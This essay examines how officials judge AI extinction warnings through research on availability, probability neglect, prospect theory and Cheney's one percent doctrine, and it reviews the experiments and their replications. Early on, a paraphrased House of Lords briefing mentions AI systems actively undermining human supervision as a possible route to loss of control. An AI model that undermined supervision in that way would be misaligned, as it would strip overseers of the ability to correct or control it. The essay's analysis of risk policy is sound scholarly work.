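# How officials judge catastrophic risk: probability neglect, availability and worst-case thinking in responses to AI extinction warnings

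## What officials are asked to judge when experts warn of extinction

An extinction warning is a claim by experts that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. Officials (ministers, legislators, civil servants and political staff) have to decide how to respond. Psychologists and legal scholars have spent half a century studying how people weigh rare disasters, and have found two opposite errors. People fear some risks as if the probability did not matter, and ignore others because nobody remembers them happening. It is unclear whether either error explains what officials do about AI, partly because people disagree about what the right response would be.

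A minister with a few staff hears from credible people that a technology now under development could end humanity, and from other credible people that it could not, or not soon. There is no past case to consult. The minister can wait, fund research, require companies to test their systems before release, or try to negotiate a ban. The minister has to weigh whatever benefits the country would lose under an unnecessary ban against the possibility of extinction if a necessary ban is never imposed.

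A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 shows some of what British legislators have to work with. It describes two ways people might lose control of AI. They might stop supervising systems that had become too fast or too opaque to follow, or the systems might actively undermine supervision. Some experts think this could threaten human existence if such a system controlled, for example, weapons or financial systems. Experts disagree about whether and when active loss of control will become a significant risk. The proposals in the briefing range from compulsory testing before release to a ban on superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at every mental task. The briefing also quotes Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, who said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but called it "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause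 harm".

### The 2023 statement

The best-known extinction warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence. Its main claim is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reporter Roose (2023) wrote in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of its release.

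The signatories made the extinction statement hard to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed. Leaders of Meta, another large AI developer, did not. A few signatories were current or former public officials, including US congressman Ted Lieu and former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid.

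The Center for AI Safety wanted the sentence to be short so that people who found the subject awkward could speak up and everyone could see how many others shared the concern. It served that purpose well but is a thin basis for a decision. A minister who reads it learns how bad the outcome would be and who is worried, but not how likely extinction is, when or how it would happen, or what policy to adopt.

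### Expected loss, and the missing number

The usual way to combine likelihood with severity is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky shows why the multiplication matters with a bet that has a 98% chance of winning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. The wins are worth 0.98 × $10 = $9.80 a round on average and the losses cost 0.02 × $1,000 = $20, so the player loses an average of $10.20 a round. Yet somebody who plays twenty rounds has about a two-in-three chance of winning them all.

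Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the same formula gives an expected loss from extinction of 80 million lives if the probability is 1%. If the probability is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which is still a serious hazard but one to be weighed alongside many others. The benefit of a policy depends on how much of this expected loss it would remove. A testing law that cut the probability by a tenth would save 8 million expected lives in the first case and 800 in the second. The law and its costs are the same in both cases, and the benefit differs only because of the initial probability, which the warning did not include.

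Perhaps nobody can supply the probability. Economists use the word risk for situations where people know the probabilities or can estimate them from a record, as an insurer does with house fires. They use the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Some experts do attach percentages to extinction from AI. Officials have to judge whether such a percentage is a measurement or just a way of expressing worry, because that determines whether the arithmetic above is useful.

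### Judging by what comes to mind

People who don't have a figure for how likely something is still form an impression of its likelihood. Psychologists call the mental shortcuts people use to do this heuristics, and the regular errors these shortcuts produce are called biases. In *Judgement under uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described such shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective", but said they also lead to systematic errors.

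The most important heuristic here is availability, which means judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. To test it, Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words, excluding words of fewer than three letters. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are much easier to recall than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median answer was that each letter came first twice as often as third, and paying people for accuracy made no difference.

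Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the only eight consonants that a published word count had found to be more common in third place than in first. For most other consonants, judging by ease of recall would have given the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that this shortcut can mislead, but gives little evidence of how often it does. Later repetitions of the task have also found a much weaker preference for the first position.

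People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can construct examples, even when they have none to remember. In another of the 1973 tests, people compared two grids, one with three rows of eight crosses and the other with nine rows of two, and guessed which contained more paths from top to bottom. Both contained 512, but 46 of the 54 people chose the wide, shallow grid, where paths are easier to trace by eye. Nobody can remember an example of human extinction, so everybody has to imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge unprecedented events by trying to construct a story that leads to them. An event would then seem nearly impossible if they couldn't think of a plausible story, and probable if they found one gripping. They suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war might make a real one seem more likely. This part of their paper was untested speculation.

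Five years later, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) brought availability into the study of danger with *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They arranged 41 causes of death in the United States in 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair killed more people. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose it. The students also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many people.

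Another group of students was told that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year, and then estimated the yearly deaths from other causes directly. The table gives some of their average answers, calculated as geometric means so that a few wild guesses don't dominate.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
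| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

In these answers, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people also tended to rate dramatic deaths too high and quiet ones too low, compared with other causes of similar frequency. They suspected that newspaper coverage contributed to this. In the local paper they surveyed, homicide received 9.6 times as many reports as suicide, although suicide was more common. They also explained the bias to a new group of students and asked them to resist it, but these students did no better than others who had heard no explanation. This suggests that a training session may not correct the bias in officials either.

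It is unclear how far this carries over to extinction. The smallpox row offers some evidence that it does, since the students estimated dozens of deaths a year from a disease that had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. But smallpox had killed people within living memory, whereas human extinction has never happened. The finding about dramatic deaths is also less secure than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 figures with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. News coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the original American study, and the pooled evidence pointed towards no such distortion. The number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. If that holds for officials, headlines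 about AI may influence them less than the textbook account implies, and never having known a victim may matter more. However, nobody in these studies was deciding policy, and estimating annual deaths differs from judging the chance of a single event.

### Why "overreaction" needs a yardstick

Saying that officials overreact to a danger or discount it requires a standard for the correct response. The psychologists had one because they could count letters or look up death rates. Tversky and Kahneman noted that every problem they set had an objectively correct answer, but that a recession or a divorce is essentially unique, so counting past instances cannot establish its probability.

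A forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, because there is only one trial and nobody would be left to record an extinction. If the true chance over twenty years were 5% and governments did nothing, humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving, and officials who had dismissed the warning would then look sensible. If strict rules cut the chance to 1%, humanity would very probably survive too. Cautious officials would credit the rules, while those who had dismissed the warning would say there had never been anything to prevent, and survival would be consistent with both explanations. Smaller accidents along the way might change the debate, but they could not settle it.

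This is a severe form of a familiar problem. Yudkowsky quotes Nassim Taleb's remark that prevention "is not easily perceived, measured, or rewarded", since people can add up what a precaution cost but can't observe the disaster it stopped. Even a disaster that does happen is a poor guide to whether the earlier decision was reasonable. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) that Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood at a drawbridge. Among those told only what the city knew beforehand, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to require precautions. Among those also told that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city negligent for taking none. Telling people to disregard the outcome hardly changed the result.

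Tversky and Kahneman argued that even if the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, heuristics distort people's estimates in knowable ways. An analyst who knows which heuristic someone is using may therefore be able to tell whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low. This is harder for AI because the same heuristic can distort estimates in either direction. Davies and Roy-Stang, reviewing biases that could affect AI safety, observe that a run of headlines about existential risk could make people think it more likely than the evidence warrants, while the absence of any remembered extinction could make them think it less likely. Without knowing how strong each effect is, an analyst cannot tell whether a given minister overestimates or underestimates the risk.

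Officials' judgments therefore have to be assessed indirectly. One way is to compare what officials do with what experts estimate, though the experts may be wrong themselves. Another is to check whether officials' responses change with the probability. An official who would respond in exactly the same way to a chance of one in a hundred and a chance of one in a million is ignoring probability, whatever the true figure is. This is a mistake only to someone who thinks probability should matter to the choice, and some serious people hold that it should matter very little when the worst outcomes are possible.

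### Four views of what officials do

There are four competing views of how officials respond to extinction warnings. The first is that they overreact because a frightening enough outcome makes them ignore how likely it is, an error known as probability neglect. Defenders of worst-case planning reply that prioritizing the worst outcome is sometimes the right policy, and they draw on rules such as the one percent doctrine and maximin. The third view is that officials do too little because they discount disasters that nobody has lived through. The fourth is that bias explains less than it seems to, and that officials are mostly responding to their incentives and to limited evidence.

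## The view that fear makes officials overreact

The idea that fear makes governments overreact owes most to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Soon after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans were refusing to fly and some were buying gas masks, Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He thought politicians can end up passing laws that neglect probability too, because they answer to frightened voters.

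Sunstein argues that when emotions run high, differences in probability change behaviour far less than they should. In his view, it isn't fully rational to treat a 1% chance of disaster as nearly equivalent to a 10% chance, let alone a 99% chance. He accepts that a risk of one in a thousand troubles people more than a risk of one in 100,000, and that people think harder about probability when they can see what they would have to give up for a precaution.

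Probability neglect and misuse of the availability heuristic often occur together, but they are different errors. People who judge a disaster's likelihood by how easily they recall examples still use an estimate, even if it is a bad one, while people who neglect probability don't use an estimate even when they have one or could get one. An accurate figure should therefore calm the first group but have little effect on the second. Sunstein concedes that the two errors are usually hard to tell apart outside the laboratory, but if experts publish a probability and people ignore it, neglect becomes the more likely explanation.

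Probability neglect can also produce complacency. Sunstein thinks people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" when they should be asking how unsafe they are. In insurance experiments he describes, people paid almost nothing to cover risks below some threshold and far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on a given trip was 0.00000025. The same habit could lead a government to ignore a hazard for years and then spend lavishly on it after one alarming story, even though its probability had barely changed.

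People are somewhat insensitive to probability even without fear, because small numbers mean little to most of them. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein cites, found that people offered about the same insurance premium on average against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these figures. But even when people could compare two figures side by side, in a study of serious road injuries, they would pay only 20% more to cut their risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. Sunstein's distinctive claim is that emotion makes this insensitivity much worse, even for probabilities that people understand perfectly well.

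### Electric shocks and arsenic

His main evidence came from an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. Other people imagined some chance of a $20 penalty instead. The chance was 1% for some participants and 99% for others.

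The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the cash penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10, an increase of less than half, although the shock had become 99 times more likely. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth about $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, so the median offer of $7 was roughly seventy times too high.

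Sunstein then ran an experiment closer to the decisions that regulators make. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, using figures similar to those before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the time. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others. Half of the students read only that the disease was cancer, while the other half also read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. That description added little information, since many cancers are like this, so a student who cared only about the size of the risk had no strong reason to respond to it.

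Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, reported a repeat of the experiment with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table shows the average payments in both experiments.

| Experiment | Wording | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Larger payment ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago | Vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
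| Harvard | Plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard | Vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

A tenfold difference in risk never produced a tenfold difference in payment, and in both experiments the vivid wording shrank the ratio between payments further. The Harvard students who read the vivid wording in effect offered $25 million per cancer prevented at the larger risk and $211 million at the smaller one. A regulator who spent money this way would save far fewer people than the same budget could.

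The Chicago result is weaker than its ratios make it look. Sunstein reported that the difference between the plain and vivid groups was not statistically significant. In dollars they hardly differed, since the higher risk added $123 to the average payment under the plain wording and $108 under the vivid one. The vivid wording seems to have raised payments at both risk levels, which is evidence that gruesome language makes people pay more, but not that it makes them ignore probability. The Harvard figures fit the theory much better, but they come from groups of 13 to 20 people.

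### How neglect differs from ordinary overweighting

Psychologists knew long before 2002 that people give small probabilities too much weight, so it is reasonable to ask whether probability neglect is anything new. The standard account is prospect theory, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman published a formula for these weights in 1992. For losses it is

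w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69,

where p is the probability and w(p) is the weight it receives. The number g measures how sensitive people are to probability. If g were 1, every weight would equal its probability, and lower values of g bend the curve. For a 1% chance, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042. The bottom is (0.042 + 0.993)^1.45, or about 1.05. The weight is therefore about 0.04, so people treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as a perfectly rational person would treat a 4% chance. By the same formula a 10% chance counts as about 17%, and a 99% chance as about 94.5%.

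The two weights predict the cash results well. Multiplying them by $20 gives 80 cents at a 1% risk and $18.90 at 99%, close to the $1 and $18 that people offered. The $1 offered to avoid the small risk was five times the expected loss of 20 cents, but ordinary overweighting explains this without a theory about fear.

The formula fits the shock results poorly. If people would pay about $10 to avoid a guaranteed shock, it predicts that they would pay about 40 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, but they offered $7. To match that, a 1% chance would need nearly three quarters of the weight of a 99% chance. The curve would have to rise sharply as soon as the shock became possible, then stay almost flat until it was nearly certain. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that prospect theory alone gives no reason for the shape of the curve to depend on the kind of harm or its description.

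The difference matters for extinction warnings. A 1% chance of extinction is 10,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million chance, but the formula gives it only about 550 times the weight, if it holds for probabilities far below those used to fit it. An official who overweighted small risks in this way would exaggerate the one-in-a-million warning but still treat the 1% warning as far more serious, whereas an official who neglected probability completely would respond to both in the same way. Evidence that officials give small risks too much weight is therefore not enough to establish Sunstein's view.

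### How private fear becomes policy

The theory needs to explain how public fear reaches the officials who write regulations. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, had already offered an explanation, the availability cascade. It begins when a resident, an activist or a reporter publicises a possible harm. The publicity makes the harm easier to bring to mind, so more people find it plausible and talk about it, which brings more publicity. People who know nothing about the subject take the number of worried neighbours as evidence that the harm is real. Those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, which makes opinion look more united than it is. Politicians then respond to what looks like overwhelming demand. Their response can increase the fear, since people may reasonably assume that a government would not regulate something harmless.

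Availability explains most of this process, and probability neglect explains why reassurance fails to stop it. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s, residents came to believe that the waste was making their children ill. The health department publicised controlled studies that had found little evidence of harm, but according to the residents' leader, Lois Gibbs, the numbers "had no meaning" to residents. Sunstein repeats her account of a divorced mother of three sick children who looked at the figures, started crying and asked whether she was going to die. Congress later created a national programme to clean up abandoned waste sites, and Sunstein argues that it did so without carefully considering how likely the sites were to hurt anyone.

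The campaign against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, followed a similar course in 1989. Campaigners said Alar caused cancer in children. The EPA cautioned that the probability of cancer for any one child was low, but this did little to reduce the demand for action.

Officials may also have their own reasons to take visible action. Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser coined the term "action bias" in 2000 for excessive preventive action, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that it is especially likely when officials can get credit for responding, from the public or themselves. They give airport security as an example. Governments spent heavily on screening after 2001 even though tests repeatedly found that screeners missed weapons, and long queues may have caused deaths by leading travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

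This can be reconciled with Taleb's remark, quoted earlier, that nobody rewards prevention, if voters reward officials for being seen to act but can't reward them for a disaster that didn't happen. Fear would then push officials towards visible measures, such as a summit or an emergency law, whether or not these reduce the risk much. It would do less to encourage quiet technical work on the same danger.

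A measure that only reassures people can still be worthwhile. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare it to the sound of police horses at night, which calms residents even though patrol cars may be better at catching criminals. Fear is unpleasant, and it can do economic damage if people stop flying or opening their post. Sunstein thought governments should first try to inform people, but that a cheap measure might be justified if the fear persisted. This makes it harder to call a policy an overreaction, since a law that prevents hardly any deaths might still be worth its cost if it calms people.

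To guard against overreaction, Sunstein preferred to give specialists more power and require them to do quantitative analysis. He saw the beginnings of this in a 1980 Supreme Court case about workplace chemicals. The workplace safety agency had argued that it could regulate a substance simply because it caused cancer. The Court disagreed and required the agency to show a significant risk, suggesting that one in a thousand might well qualify and one in a billion would not. Kuran and Sunstein similarly wanted to insulate civil servants from mass demands for new rules and to give the public a database of scientific findings about risks. All of these safeguards work only if someone can produce a credible probability. A regulator who had to show that the risk of human extinction was "significant" in the Court's sense would have to choose between experts' guesses.

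The historical cases are only suggestive evidence about officials. Sunstein said that he could not demonstrate the point rigorously, and he chose episodes in which he already believed the danger was small. A fair test would also include frightening warnings that turned out to be right, and compare how governments responded to them. The cases also do not show what officials were thinking. Even if terrified voters were neglecting probability, a legislator could know that a waste site was probably harmless and vote to clean it up with the next election in mind.

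### Attempts to repeat the experiments

The shock experiment was one of several in Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper. In another, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they picked, 70% chose the kiss. This fitted the idea that emotional outcomes lose less of their appeal as they become less likely. Later tests of this idea have had mixed results.

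Many Labs 2, a large project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, ran the kiss experiment again with 7,218 people. In that study, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to replicate the original paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and records it as a failure.

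That seriously weakens the general claim that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, but it doesn't settle whether fear does. A kiss is something people hope for, and the project did not repeat the shock experiment. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) ran a version of the shock experiment in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asking people how much they would want to be paid to accept a painful but harmless shock. The amount did not vary between a 1% chance of the shock and certainty. Since Sunstein and Zeckhauser advocate the theory, the finding would be more persuasive if an independent group had obtained the same result.

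*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) used a better way to separate probability neglect from ordinary overweighting. The researchers asked 82 students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a medicine, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then made 44 choices between medicines that each carried some chance of a side effect, and 44 matching choices between gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. For example, a student who would pay 15 francs to avoid fever and 20 to avoid diarrhoea might choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of diarrhoea. The matching gamble would be between a 15% chance of losing 15 francs and a 10% chance of losing 20.

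Students who treated the two kinds of loss alike would have made the same choice in both versions. The students actually made the same choice only 55% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. Suter and colleagues then checked which of two models better predicted each student's decisions. One was prospect theory, with the bend of the curve fitted to that student's choices. The other was a rule that ignores probability and picks the option with the less bad worst outcome. They call this rule minimax, and it is the same as maximin.

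Among students who saw the side effects without prices, prospect theory predicted choices about money better than a rule that ignores probability did for 95%. For choices about side effects, prospect theory was the better model for only 29%, the rule was better for 31%, and neither beat random guessing for the remaining 40%. Results were much the same for other students, who were reminded of the price they had put on each side effect, so the difference between money and side effects probably did not arise because only money was expressed in numbers.

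These results support a limited version of Sunstein's claim. Some people do seem to ignore probability when the outcome is unpleasant enough, and a more steeply bent curve can't easily account for their choices. But they were a minority, and it isn't certain that emotion was responsible. On a ten-point scale of how upset they would be, students rated the side effects at 6.3 on average and the matching money losses at 5.7, a small gap to explain such a large change in behaviour. Students were also less sensitive to probability when the money losses were more upsetting, but those losses were also much bigger.

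The share of people who appear to neglect probability depends heavily on which model researchers use for comparison. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 153 students in Belgium and classified about 61% as ignoring probability when they chose between side effects. Their alternative model was a strict calculation of expected value, so a student who considered probability but distorted it, as prospect theory describes, might have fitted neither model well and ended up in the wrong group. The 31% from the earlier experiment is probably a better estimate of complete neglect, though it is not very precise because so many students were left unclassified.

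Philips and colleagues also tested whether people neglect probability because they are too rushed or overloaded to think about it. They told half of the students to answer as fast as possible and the others to take their time. The proportion ignoring probability was the same in both groups. The researchers suggest that people may instead be trying to avoid regret, but they had not tested this. If they are right, giving a minister a longer briefing and another week to think may not help much.

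Students choosing between imaginary medicines differ from ministers deciding about AI, but some of the differences may matter less than they seem to. Officials are older than students, but Frank and Pachur's *The affect gap in risky choice* found a similar gap between emotional and unemotional choices in younger and older adults. Officials also decide on behalf of others, but an experiment by Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier, cited by Philips and colleagues, found that the gap persists when people choose for somebody else. Other researchers have found reduced sensitivity to probability with quite different outcomes, such as unpleasant smells in *Money does not stink* (2020). *Feeling the numbers* (2014) gives the example of a $100 voucher towards a romantic dinner, compared with one towards an electricity bill.

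The experiments make it fairly likely that people respond less to probability when an outcome upsets them, despite the failure of the kiss experiment. Complete indifference to probability looks much less common than the original shock result implied. Assuming that worse outcomes would produce more neglect, and extinction the most, means extrapolating from mild harms such as fevers and small shocks to an event that people may hardly feel anything about.

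### Which warnings about AI should cause neglect

If Sunstein is right, the effect of an extinction warning should depend on how it makes officials feel. These warnings should frighten people, partly because the outcome is as bad as any could be. Decades of films have also given people images of machines turning on humanity, and Sunstein thought a key question was whether people could visualise the worst case. He describes a study in which people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, although the second policy also covers terrorism. By the same logic, an official might support more spending to stop an AI from releasing an engineered plague than to prevent extinction by any route.

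People may also fear a danger more when they can blame someone for it. Sunstein cites experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which people blame on somebody else, with radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. When the stated risks were identical, people saw the waste as much more threatening and were more willing to act against it. The extra outrage over the waste had almost as much effect as multiplying the risk by 4,000. Advanced AI resembles nuclear waste more than radon in this respect, because private companies are building it and exposing everyone else to whatever risk it carries.

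Disagreement among experts could add to the alarm. W. Kip Viscusi gave people two conflicting estimates of a risk, one from government and one from industry, and found that they gave more weight to the more frightening estimate, whichever side it came from. Officials who hear from both worried and unworried AI researchers might lean towards the worried ones. Reassurance may not help, since Sunstein reports that people become more concerned about a small risk when they discuss it, even if most of what is said is trustworthy assurance that the risk is tiny.

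Other features of AI extinction warnings make a fearful overreaction seem less likely. There are no victims whose families can speak to reporters, as the mothers of sick children could at Love Canal, and no agreed account of how AI would cause extinction. The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety is closer to the plain wording in the arsenic experiment than to the vivid wording, because it mentions extinction without describing it. Anyone who found the outcome too abstract to picture would feel little fear that could make them ignore its probability, and might simply classify the risk as "safe". Film imagery could even encourage this if it makes the danger seem like fiction. The head of MI5 took care to say that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, presumably because he expected the association to make the warning less credible.

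Many officials also feel warmly about AI, which they hope will bring economic growth and better public services. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) describes how learning about a technology's benefits makes people feel better about it and so judge its risks to be lower. Sunstein likewise thought that people who like a product tend not to think about its dangers, even when the probability of harm isn't low. A finance minister who has just heard a forecast of AI-driven growth may be less inclined to overreact than the theory's usual examples suggest.

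The theory therefore predicts that a detailed story with recognisable victims will produce a strong response that hardly changes with the probability, while a one-sentence statement will produce a weaker response or none. The 2023 statement may also have started an availability cascade, since its organisers meant it to show how widely the concern was shared. Kuran and Sunstein would not have considered this a fault in itself. They thought such campaigns sometimes benefit society, and a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one.

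Even officials who did neglect probability would not necessarily overreact. In the shock experiment, people paid far too much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, but their concern barely grew as the chance approached certainty. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note in passing that neglect leads people to do too little to reduce risks that are already likely. They write mostly about overreaction because they assume that dreadful events are nearly always very improbable. An official who responds the same way at every probability will probably do too much if the chance of extinction is one in a million, but could do far too little if it is 10%. Whether fear makes officials overreact to AI therefore depends partly on the probability of extinction, which experts disagree about.

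Sunstein also made an exception that may cover AI. He distinguished risk from Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities, and accepted that under such uncertainty it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He thought the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, might have been such a case. Although he considered the public's fear out of proportion, he did not condemn the government's extensive precautions, because nobody knew at the time how likely a major attack was. An official who gives little weight to probability when preparing for an AI catastrophe might defend that choice on the same grounds.

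## The one percent doctrine and the case for planning on the worst

Dick Cheney, US vice president under George W. Bush, is the best-known official to have deliberately set probability aside. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read his account aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title. As Suskind tells it, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that the matter was "not about our analysis".

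The CIA had reasons to worry about one of the scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had worked for Pakistan's atomic energy commission and helped to found an Islamist group. An informant had told the CIA that the group once approached Libya about building nuclear weapons. But Mahmood might have gone to Kandahar for another reason. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books in 2008, contrasts two ways of handling such doubts. Traditionally, officials work out what they would do if a report were true, while analysts try to establish whether it is. Under Cheney's rule, officials act as soon as there is a significant chance, however small, that the report is true. Suskind thought this separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had until then linked.

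Unlike people who neglect probability, Cheney mentioned the odds and chose to override them, without saying that an attack was likely. An official who responds the same way to a 1% chance and a 50% chance may therefore be following a policy, and not just be frightened.

### From Kandahar to Iraq

Waldron argues that the same reasoning could justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In his account, some American officials lied about being convinced that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, while others sincerely thought it possible. Few of the sincere officials would have put the probability as low as 1%. They might have said that one in three or one in five such regimes would turn out to have the weapons. Either figure is well above the doctrine's 1% threshold, so further evidence could have changed the decision only if it almost ruled the weapons out.

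Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. By 2008, Waldron wrote, the invasion had led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and a civil war, and had left the United States unable to use force under the doctrine anywhere else. He thinks the doctrine could justify torture too. Many people who oppose torture would allow it if they were certain a prisoner knew where a nuclear bomb was about to go off. An official who treats a 1% chance as a certainty would have to allow it in far more doubtful cases.

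The doctrine permitted the Iraq war but may not have caused it. Waldron thinks the war's real purpose was to show what happens to governments that defy the United States. A one-in-five chance of such weapons is also a serious risk, so an official who cared about probability might have supported some strong response. The doctrine's main failing in this case was that it gave officials no reason to consider the harm and expense of a war, or whether something less drastic, such as further inspections, would be enough.

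In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security technologist Bruce Schneier made this omission the first of four objections. Every decision has drawbacks and benefits, he wrote, and people who plan only for the worst outcome consider only half of them. They also expect their opponents to prove that the worst outcome is impossible, which nobody can do. They treat ignorance as a reason to act, because they can fill gaps in their knowledge with imagination. And they can defend any position or its opposite. Saddam Hussein might have used nuclear weapons if nobody invaded Iraq, but an invasion might have set off violence across the Middle East.

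Worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument, so officials have, unsurprisingly, applied the doctrine selectively. In *The one per cent doctrine*, Bertram (2008) observed that the doctrine's supporters limited it to military and terrorist threats, although climate change could also be catastrophic. Sunstein had pointed out that Cheney's reasoning was much the same as the precautionary principle favoured by environmentalists, and the Cayman Compass column *Going Cheney on climate* (2009) used Cheney's reasoning to argue for clean energy. If officials treat a 1% chance as certain only for dangers that already worry them, they use the doctrine more to defend their decisions than to reach them.

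Despite these views, Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't expect AI to cause extinction. He had read the statement as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and admitted he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". A minister could likewise agree with the statement and still reject Cheney's rule.

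### What the rule does to the arithmetic

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth buying, but a $200 billion one would not. An official who follows Cheney treats the disaster as certain, so the expected loss becomes the full $10 trillion and both precautions look like bargains. The table adds two costlier precautions and a column for an official who thinks the loss has no limit.

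| Cost of a fully effective precaution | Using the expected loss | Treating 1% as certain | Treating the loss as unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $200 billion | Reject | Buy | Buy |
| $9 trillion | Reject | Buy | Buy |
| $20 trillion | Reject | Reject | Buy |

Cheney's rule allows an official to spend up to a hundred times the expected loss from a threat, which becomes unaffordable when there are many threats. A hundred separate dangers of this kind have a combined expected loss of $10 trillion, but an official who treated each as certain could justify spending $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The money for more likely disasters would run out long before spending reached that level.

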